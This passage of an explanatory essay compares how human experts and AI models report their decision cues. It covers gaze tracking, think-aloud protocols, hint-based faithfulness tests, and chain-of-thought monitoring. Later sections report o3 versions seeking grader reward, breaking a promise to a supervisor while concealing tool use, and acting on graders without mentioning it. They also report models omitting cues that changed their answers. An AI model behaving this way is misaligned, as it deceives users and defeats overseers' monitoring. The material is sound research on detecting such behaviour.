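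The 8% figure needs some caution because tumours are usually small, so even 8% may be much more than their share of the image. The device also had an average error of 1.2 degrees, or a little over a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. When readers pressed a key to select a tumour, the last recorded gaze point fell exactly on it in only about 6% of the cases that Wu and colleagues tested. People can also examine a small spot without looking at its exact centre, so the readers may have spent more time inspecting tumours than the 8% suggests. The device's error is another reason not to treat the recording as a list of cues, since a gaze point a centimetre off may land on the wrong one.

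Wu and colleagues counted a tumour as recognised only if the reader selected it with one key and then accepted it with another, not merely because the reader had looked at it. They also trained a model to tell from the image and a second or two of gaze whether a reader was about to act on a particular spot or was still searching. It was right about 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So gaze carries some information about what a reader intends, but not enough to replace the key presses.

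Where experts look doesn't reliably show which cues they use. Radiologists sometimes fixate a nodule and still report a clear lung, and the Plymouth doctors opened facts about a patient that had no measurable effect on their decisions. Experts can also use a cue without looking directly at it, as when the texture of a whole breast makes a radiologist suspicious. This is less of a problem when the cues are words or numbers on a screen, because people have to look almost directly at small print to read it. If a doctor never looked at the line that gives a patient's family history, the developer can be fairly sure that it did not affect the decision, but can't safely conclude the same about a part of an X-ray that a radiologist never looked at.

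Gaze is most useful for suggesting which cues to test. If a radiologist keeps looking back at a faint shadow, a researcher can edit the shadow out of the X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. Bilalić and colleagues ran a similar test by moving one chess piece. The players' eye movements suggested that the smothered mate was holding them back, and the altered position confirmed it.

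## Think-aloud studies and what experts leave out

An eye-tracker can show that a radiologist keeps looking back at a faint shadow, but not what the radiologist thinks it is. One way to find out is to have the radiologist think aloud while reading the X-ray. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out a theory of when such reports are accurate. They thought psychologists had wrongly dismissed several kinds of verbal report by treating them all as introspection. What a person says while solving a problem may be good evidence, even if the same person's explanation an hour later is not.

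### Which reports to trust

According to the theory, people can report only what they are paying attention to or what they remember of it. Short-term memory holds perhaps four items at once, and new items push out old ones. If a thought is already in words, such as "carry the three", a person can say it aloud without disturbing the thinking. Putting an image into words takes time and may leave parts out, but it shouldn't change the course of the thinking.

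Reports become unreliable when a question is about something the person never attended to, as "Why did you do that?" often is. "How do you usually do this?" is risky too, because people may answer from general knowledge of how one ought to do it. Ericsson and Simon attribute many of Nisbett and Wilson's results to questions about information people had never noticed, so that they had to infer an answer. By the same standard, the Plymouth doctors' ratings of their cues were weak evidence, because the doctors gave them after judging 130 patients and had to generalise over all of them.

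The wording of a question also matters, because a doctor who remembers nothing about a case can still answer "yes" to "Did you consider the family history?" The evidence is better if the doctor names family history when asked what they considered, and better still if they mention it unprompted while deciding.

Practice makes thinking harder to report. As a skill becomes automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person cannot report them. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides its intermediate steps. Recognising something familiar takes only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no steps in memory either. A radiologist may therefore recognise a nodule but be unable to say what made it look like one. If the theory is right, experts will say least about the most practised parts of their work.

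### A short protocol

Ericsson and Simon give the example of multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. The table gives an invented protocol, showing what a person might say and how a researcher could code it.

| What the person says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Seventeen times forty-five." | Reads the problem |
| "Seven fives, thirty-five, carry three." | Multiplies digits, carries |
| "Twenty-eight, thirty-one. Three hundred and fifteen." | First partial result (7 × 45) |
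| "Ten forty-fives, four hundred and fifty." | Second partial result (10 × 45) |
| "Seven hundred and sixty-five." | Adds, gives answer |

To choose the codes, the researcher first works out how a person could do the task. In this case, the person could use the method in the table or add 17 × 40 (680) to 17 × 5 (85). Both methods give 765, so the researcher can't identify the method from the answer alone, but can from a mention of 315 or 680. Errors can help too. Someone who uses the method in the table but forgets to add the carried three will get 735, which is an unlikely mistake with the other method.

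The protocol doesn't show how the person knew that seven fives are thirty-five. They retrieved the answer from memory in one step, so they had no intermediate steps to report.

A doctor's protocol leaves more room for interpretation, so two people often code it separately and compare their results. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the coders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of statements and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.8, which researchers usually consider very good. But a high kappa only shows that both coders understood the speaker in the same way, and the speaker could still be wrong.

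### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

If talking changes how experts solve a problem, even an accurate protocol won't describe how they normally work. The theory predicts that just thinking aloud will at most slow people down, but that having to give reasons will affect their performance in other ways.

Ericsson and Simon cite experiments that support both predictions. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart solved as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. People who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version later. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, giving the reasons silently helped just as much, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather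 than from saying them aloud.

Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), thinking aloud had no effect on performance when people only voiced their thoughts, but improved it when they also had to provide something extra, such as an explanation.

However, an average of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students had to work out which of two gambles would pay more on average. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, and had no significant effect on anagrams or on puzzles about visual patterns. Over all four tasks, it made no significant difference. The theory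 can explain the lower accuracy in addition, because talking interferes with remembering the partial sums, but it doesn't explain the result for gambles, where thinking aloud should not have affected accuracy.

Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. Compared with what students said while working, these reports showed substantial forgetting or invention in every task.

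Putting something into words can also do harm, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who had described a bank robber's face from memory were worse at picking him out later. This doesn't directly contradict the theory, because describing a remembered face isn't thinking aloud. Describing can also help, as in an experiment by Freund, mentioned by Ericsson and Simon, where describing scenes made people better at recognising them later. Still, the 1990 finding is a reason for caution with radiologists, who seem to judge partly by textures they have no words for.

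People's own impressions don't settle whether thinking aloud affects their performance. In Choi and Arguello (2026), *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, 44 people thought aloud while researching a topic online. Eight said afterwards that it had divided their attention, and five said it had helped them focus. These are late reports about what influenced them, the least reliable kind according to the theory. Russo and colleagues recommend testing for effects instead of relying on theory. A developer could do this by having some experts work silently and comparing their accuracy with that of experts who think aloud.

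### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons often teach by talking through an operation as they perform it, so researchers can measure how much of the skill they put into words. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards, the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and added anything they thought they had left out.

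An analyst then questioned the surgeons closely about what they had done and decided, a method called cognitive task analysis. From their answers, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 14 or 16 decisions (the paper gives both numbers). The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
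|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that after years of practice, experts have lost access to many of their own steps and decisions. That seems too strong, because the same surgeons supplied the missing items once somebody asked the right questions. Some items, such as lubricating the instrument, may also have seemed too obvious to mention. But the list of decisions includes how hard the surgeon can push without harming the patient, which a trainee could hardly learn by watching.

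Using the interviews as the standard has another problem. A surgeon who answers a probing question may be remembering a decision or working out what a sensible surgeon would do, and the list doesn't show which. The list also pools three surgeons' answers, so surgeon B may be counted as omitting a step that only surgeon A takes.

Later studies found similar gaps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the airway through the front of the neck. This time, three other surgeons helped establish the list of steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

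In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the thigh. Surgeons who explained it unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The researchers report that a structured interview produced a much fuller account, but they interviewed only one surgeon this way.

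Those three studies share several researchers. A separate Canadian team found that experts omitted less, averaging 27% to 40%, when describing basic skills such as stitching and splinting (Yeung, McMillan and colleagues, 2017, *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*). None of these percentages is precise, because the studies used only about three surgeons per procedure. Still, in all of the studies, experts who were trying to be thorough left out a good deal, including more than half of the decisions where researchers counted those separately.

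Experts also misdescribe the thinking they do report. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied psychologists with varying levels of expertise as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the results. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate, and errors were more common where the work involved more abstract thinking.

### Catching a ball without knowing how

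In the surgical studies, nobody knew for certain how the surgeons made their decisions. Catching a ball is a better test, because earlier experiments had established what guides people when a ball comes straight towards them. They use their angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal they look as they follow the ball. If the ball is going to reach their eyes, this angle rises throughout the flight, but more and more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land in front of them, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their heads. People run so that the angle keeps rising more and more slowly, which brings them to the ball.

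Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they knew where to go to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and even that student got the rule wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, and would run forward if it was closer to the thrower than to them. But a person facing the ball can't see when it reaches its highest point, and players start running before it does.

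The researchers then told 24 other people about the angle of gaze and asked how it would change during various throws. People were mostly right about balls that would land short, fly overhead or arrive high or low. For a ball they would catch at eye level, their average accuracy was only 28%, yet they were just as confident. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does.

In a final experiment, nine people caught balls while concentrating on their gaze, and after each throw chose which of seven descriptions best matched how it had moved. On the catch closest to eye level, only one chose correctly. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed level, which is a fairly small mistake because the rise does slow down. The other two said it had dropped sharply at the end, although the video showed it rising.

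Ericsson and Simon's theory explains the first result, since catching is automatic and the players may never have attended to their gaze. The last result is harder for the theory to explain, because the researchers had told people exactly what to attend to and asked about it immediately. A robot built from the players' description would look for the highest point of the ball's flight and miss balls that the players catch.

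### From expert systems to training data

AI developers ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying if–then rules. They got the rules largely by interviewing specialists, which was so slow and difficult that they called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Developers often had to run a program on real cases, show the specialist its mistakes and ask what was missing.

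MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics, did at least as well as Stanford's own specialists in a blind comparison on ten meningitis cases. But when the computer scientist William Clancey tried to teach medical students with its rules, he found that the rules left out much of how doctors think. For example, one rule checked that a patient was an adult before considering alcoholism, but it didn't give the reason, which is that young children are rarely alcoholics. The rules also didn't explain why a doctor would consider one possibility before another.

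Developers now train language models on solutions that experts have written out step by step. These solutions are more like requested explanations than thinking aloud, because the expert usually knows the answer before writing and wants the reader to follow. Someone who worked out 17 × 45 as 315 + 450 might write 680 + 85 because it looks neater. A model could learn to multiply from that solution without learning how the expert multiplied.

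Expert accounts can be useful even if we don't know whether experts follow them. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 trainees to learn a cricothyrotomy either from the usual lesson or from one based on detailed interviews with six surgeons. On a practice model, the group taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19, and the other group scored 15.14. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews, and this favoured the group taught from them. Even so, the result suggests that a fuller account can teach people more, whether the surgeons had remembered their steps or reconstructed them.

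The difference between what experts think during a task and how they explain it later matters for cognitive alignment. In *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ*, Yamada, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of eight experienced doctors as they interviewed a simulated patient, then showed them the recordings and asked what they had been thinking. The doctors had looked at the patient's eyes less often than students did, and said that eye contact might make the patient uncomfortable. That may well be true, and it would be sensible advice for an AI that talks to patients. But the doctors gave this reason afterwards, and could have given it even if they had looked away out of habit.

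Omissions cause a different problem. If a surgeon's written steps leave out most of the decisions, a model has to fill the gaps from other examples and may do so differently from the surgeon. A robot trained on both recordings of catches and the players' explanations could also rely on the angle of its gaze but say that it watches for the highest point of the ball's flight, much like the AI that turns smokers away while citing family history.

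Developers could get closer to the steps experts take by recording them as they talk through real cases, reminding them only to keep talking. Developers could also add what experts say in later interviews, labeled separately to distinguish steps experts voiced while deciding from steps they described in response to an interviewer.

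## Whether AI models report their own cues accurately

A language model learns from human writing how people explain their answers, and it can explain its own answers the same way however it reached them. An explanation that sounds human is therefore weak evidence of human-like reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that adds by the method taught at school would describe that method 99% of the time, and a model that adds in some other way would describe it 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two kinds of model equally likely before reading such a description should afterwards be only 51% confident that the model uses the school method.

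Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as better evidence of its reasoning than it is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case much like the invented one. Researchers traced the activity inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku language model while it added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran in parallel. One produced a rough total, near 92, and the other determined that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the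 1 and then added the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but had to develop its own way of adding. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their choices using beliefs shared by those around them. The description is also a poor guide to the mistakes the model might make. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a model whose rough total is too high could answer 105.

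Anthropic says its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it reveals may come from the tools. The model also had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out any working. When a model does write its steps first, they can be part of the calculation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found signs inside the model that it had taken the square root of 64, as its written steps said. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had calculated it, but they found no sign of a calculation. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. The written steps can look equally convincing in all three cases.

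### The hint test

Tracing even a short prompt takes researchers a few hours. A quicker test uses the logic of the stocking experiment, in which researchers changed something and checked whether people mentioned it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to language models in 2025, using multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to another answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks it's C".
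3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The third step establishes that the model used the hint as a cue, and the fourth checks whether the model also stated that cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

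In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download or rent, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text changed the answer about a third of the time, which gave 10,276 cases to check. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and was only weakly related to model size.

The result also depended on the hint and the judging method. In the table, the first method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. The second searched the reasoning chains for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent chains that had none to a panel of three other models.

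| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| The question's data labels this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
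| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because they measure different things. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentioned the professor but then argued for C as if from the facts alone, the phrase search would count the response and Claude might not.

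DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of hints in Young's study, almost twice Chen's figure. Young thinks the figure was higher because the hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and that the model may also have changed. These percentages therefore describe a model under particular test conditions and aren't a general score for honesty. Both studies still found that models often leave out a cue that changed their answer, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) found the same in more than 9,000 trials.

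Models may also be selective about which hints they report. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may also acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought, where the user won't see it, but not in its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested referred to the hint in about 87% of their chains of thought but only 29% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 93% of its chains and none of its answers.

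An earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues is even more similar to the stockings experiment. They arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the position.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. A model's answer comes from a huge number of operations spread across a network, and any account in sentences must leave most of them out. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

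That is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that a chain of thought is made up because it omits the hint. But the test counts only omissions of something that changed the answer. If the clinic's AI refuses a patient the drug because they smoke, but explains only how it weighed their cholesterol, the patient doesn't learn why it refused, even if the explanation is accurate and detailed.

### Asking a model for its weights

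The hint test checks what models volunteer, while *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests what they can report when asked directly. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and invented 100 characters who each make one type of purchase, such as Macbeth, who is shopping for a flat. Each character weighs five cues, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew the weights at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

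They trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights. Then they had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression, as in policy capturing, to infer the weights behind those choices. The inferred weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each cue.

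| Correlation of stated weights with used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

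In some ways this is a better experiment than researchers can run on people. Nobody can give a person random preferences, so psychologists ask observers to guess a person's weights, which shows how well the person could have guessed them too. Here the original models made those guesses, which were almost worthless because random weights can't be guessed from common sense. The trained models also couldn't look back at their choices when they reported their weights, whereas a person who has just chosen a hundred homes may remember some of them.

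The trained models come close to the 0.80 correlation that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, because the human figure averages each person's own correlation, while the models' figures pool 500 weights from 100 characters. Like those people, the models rated a short list of named cues, and they were not asked about anything like the position of the stockings.

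Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings, much as a person may know they hate small homes without observing themselves choose a home. The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret than the others. A model uses general knowledge both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to explain the choice, so common sense could make the two agree. Still, the reports became more accurate with training, even about weights that nobody had instilled.

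### Is it worth reading chains of thought?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe reading models' reasoning for signs of trouble as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons to expect this monitoring to work. Today's models can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each word, so on difficult tasks they have to write out intermediate steps. They are also bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when instructed to.

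Barez and colleagues set a higher standard. They require a model's written steps to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant factor that influenced it. The steps aren't sound when a model makes an error and corrects it silently. One model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed its written steps would have got a different answer.

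(Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if the reasoning is also good. Under the definition used here, a model that truthfully describes a foolish decision has given a faithful explanation of it.)

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote both. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, that is strong evidence that it will, whatever else it leaves out, but the absence of suspicious text is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Barez and colleagues would keep chains of thought as a way to communicate, but want researchers to check them by intervening on the model.

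Korbak's first reason also suggests where monitoring will fail. A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so the hint test is weak evidence about long plans that a model can't carry out without writing them down. The clinic's worry is closer to the hint case, because an AI could subtract three points for smoking in a single step and never write the word "smoker". Ericsson and Simon expected similar omissions from experts, whose most practised steps leave nothing in memory to report.

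Even the long plans may not stay readable. Korbak lists four threats: models may drift away from ordinary English, developers may train the reasoning to look good, training on final answers may change the reasoning indirectly, and new designs may reason in numbers instead of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that commercial pressure could also make the plans unreadable, and recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor a model before releasing it.

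### Changing a cue that should not matter

Developers rewarded the AI in the earlier example for every prescription a patient collected. If the patients who need the drug are also the ones who collect it, an AI that aims to treat need will make the same recommendations as one that aims to get prescriptions collected. A researcher can tell them apart by keeping a patient's medical facts fixed and changing only how likely the patient is to collect the drug. That likelihood shouldn't affect a judgment of need, so if the recommendation changes, the AI is probably pursuing something else.

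*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind on versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn either to do what its users and developers want or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

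A preference stated so openly could look like a trap, and some models treat it as one. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader prefers X and the developer's leadership prefers Y. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Then they calculated

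grader gap = (how often the first copy does X) − (how often the second copy does X)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the leadership, and zero for one that ignores both. The grader's and leadership's wishes must conflict because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

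At first, X and Y were matters of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that aimed at improving ability and included no safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the models' preference for one over the other changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

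In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. Someone who tested the late version only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it more honest than the early one.

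To validate the method, the researchers trained other models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to its training. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one measure, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

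*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The increase comes from a single training run. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, and if a model shows no gap, the documents may have failed to convince it. But the main result doesn't depend on the model's self-reports, which is the method's big advantage over reading chains of thought.

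The paper reports that, in separate tests, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts they must have acted on the grader's wishes without writing about them, which reading alone would have missed. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8's internals and found signs that it was aware of being graded in about 5% of training episodes, even where it never mentioned grading.

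### Truthful and strange, or familiar and false

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 wrote in its chain of thought that the leadership wanted honesty, that a grader would want the task finished, and that breaking its promise would be deception. It then promised the supervisor never to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the user. Although its messages were ordinary, polite and false, its chain of thought truthfully described an alarming motive, and a supervisor who read that reasoning would have known to stop the model.

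The clinic would be in the same position with an AI that relies on postcodes. If the AI reports this truthfully, the doctors may find it bizarre, but they can ask whether the cue comes from a nearby heart clinic, air pollution or the habit of collecting prescriptions, and they can forbid its use in the meantime. If the AI instead cites cholesterol and family history, they will check those, find nothing wrong and approve the decision. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes them for a road sign and reports "no obstacles ahead". Its engineers would lose time looking for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

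A truthful report helps only if someone can understand it and has time to act on it. A doctor with ten minutes per patient can't do much with a list of a thousand pixel patterns. A false report can be harmless. If a model falsely reports that it added 36 and 59 by the school method, anybody can check the sum, and the method is still good advice. But when people use a report to decide whether to trust an answer they can't check, a familiar false report is more dangerous than a strange one, because it removes their reason to look further, while a strange report at least shows them that they don't understand the system yet.

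The survey by Keswani and colleagues, in which many people preferred human-like reasoning for important decisions, doesn't contradict this. It offered one AI with human-like reasoning, one with unfamiliar reasoning and one that couldn't explain itself. The first two described their reasoning accurately. Respondents couldn't choose an AI that sounds human but misdescribes its own reasoning. A buyer who can't look inside a system may have trouble telling such an AI from one that reasons like a human.

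Training for human-like explanations could produce an AI that misreports its cues. Suppose a developer shows doctors two explanations of the same recommendation and rewards the model for the one that sounds more like a colleague's. Doctors will often choose "high cholesterol and a family history" over "patients in this postcode have more heart attacks". The model will learn to write the explanation doctors choose, but the reward doesn't depend on which explanation is true, so it doesn't discourage the model from using the postcode. If training also teaches models to please their graders, as it seems to have done with o3, the problem could get worse.

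The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments trained a model to sound human and then measured how truthful it was. The addition example shows that a model can pick up a familiar false explanation without any reward for it. According to Young, Chen and colleagues also found that even when training made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

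Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' reports by training the models to match weights the researchers already knew, whether or not the answers sounded sensible. The clinic could do the same by varying each cue, measuring how much the AI's recommendations change, and training it to report those figures. This would work only for cues that somebody had thought to vary, so the AI might report the weight of cholesterol accurately and still never mention that it also relies on the postcode.

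## What happens when models are built to match human cues

Training a model to report its cues truthfully doesn't change which cues it uses. Developers can also train a model to use the cues that people use. They can then measure whether the model gets more answers right and whether people make better use of it. Better use isn't guaranteed, because a doctor can trust a model more without having better reason to.

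### A penalty for attending to the wrong places

In ordinary training, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one and calculates the loss, a number that is larger for worse answers. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Developers add a second number to the loss to bring a model's attention closer to a person's.

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, did this with models that take video from a camera worn on someone's head and describe what the wearer is doing or is about to do. An eye-tracker had recorded where the wearers looked. The method divides each frame into patches. The model gives every patch a share of its attention, and the recording gives every patch a share of the wearer's gaze. The new loss for a frame is

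loss = error in the description + λ × Σ Aᵢ log(Aᵢ / Hᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the model's share for patch i, Hᵢ is the person's share, Σ adds up the patches, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frame has three patches, and the wearer's gaze is 70% on a cup, 20% on a hand and 10% on a wall. If the model's attention shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the sum is 0.82. If they are 60%, 20% and 20%, the sum is 0.05. The sum rises most when the model attends to places where the person hardly looked. It rises less when the model ignores a place where the person did look, so a model that gave the cup all its attention would have a sum of 0.36.

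Pani and Yang tried the penalty on five models and scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by how closely their meaning matched reference descriptions. When the models predicted the next two seconds, they scored 0.59 to 0.65 without gaze and 0.68 to 0.75 with it. Descriptions of the current activity improved by 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. The models needed gaze only during training, and those trained with it kept most of their advantage on a different collection of videos.

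The gain came from the penalty, not from the extra attention layer that the method requires. With the layer alone, the best of the five models scored 0.63, slightly below its original 0.65. With the penalty it scored 0.75, and with a penalty ten times stronger it scored 0.74. Pani and Yang suspect that too strong a penalty keeps a model from attending to useful things that people don't look at.

Gaze is unusually useful for this task. People tend to look at a cup before they reach for it, so the wearer's gaze helps predict what they will do next. A radiologist's gaze has no such connection to the disease. It can help a model only if the radiologist looks at the right places, and radiologists also spend much of their time looking at things that don't affect the diagnosis.

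### Learning from radiologists' gaze

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, built a two-part network for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. One part learns to predict where radiologists look, and the other uses the predicted map when it makes the diagnosis. They then replaced the predicted map with others to see how much it mattered. The table shows how often the network was right about collapsed lungs and tuberculosis. For tuberculosis, the researchers recorded a radiologist's mouse movements instead of gaze.

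| Map that guided the network | Collapsed lung | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Random | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Recorded from radiologists | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Predicted by the network | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicted and recorded together | 88.8% | 92.6% |

The network did better with its own map than with the radiologists' real gaze, but it had learned to make that map from radiologists' gaze, so the result doesn't show that it found better places to look without their help. The result resembles bootstrapping, where a model of a doctor outperforms the doctor by being more consistent. Wu, Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that radiologists sometimes fixate on healthy spots that look suspicious, while the predicted map leaves out many of these fixations. The part of the network that predicts gaze was also trained on the correct diagnoses, so its map could contain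 information that the recordings lacked.

The difference is also small. All the accuracies for collapsed lungs are multiples of 0.4%, which fits a test set of 250 X-rays. If the test set was that size, the network's own map led to only six more correct classifications than the radiologists' map. In the tuberculosis test, a random map improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over no map, and the radiologist's real mouse movements added only another 0.5. Most of the 3-point improvement must therefore have come from something other than information about where the radiologist pointed.

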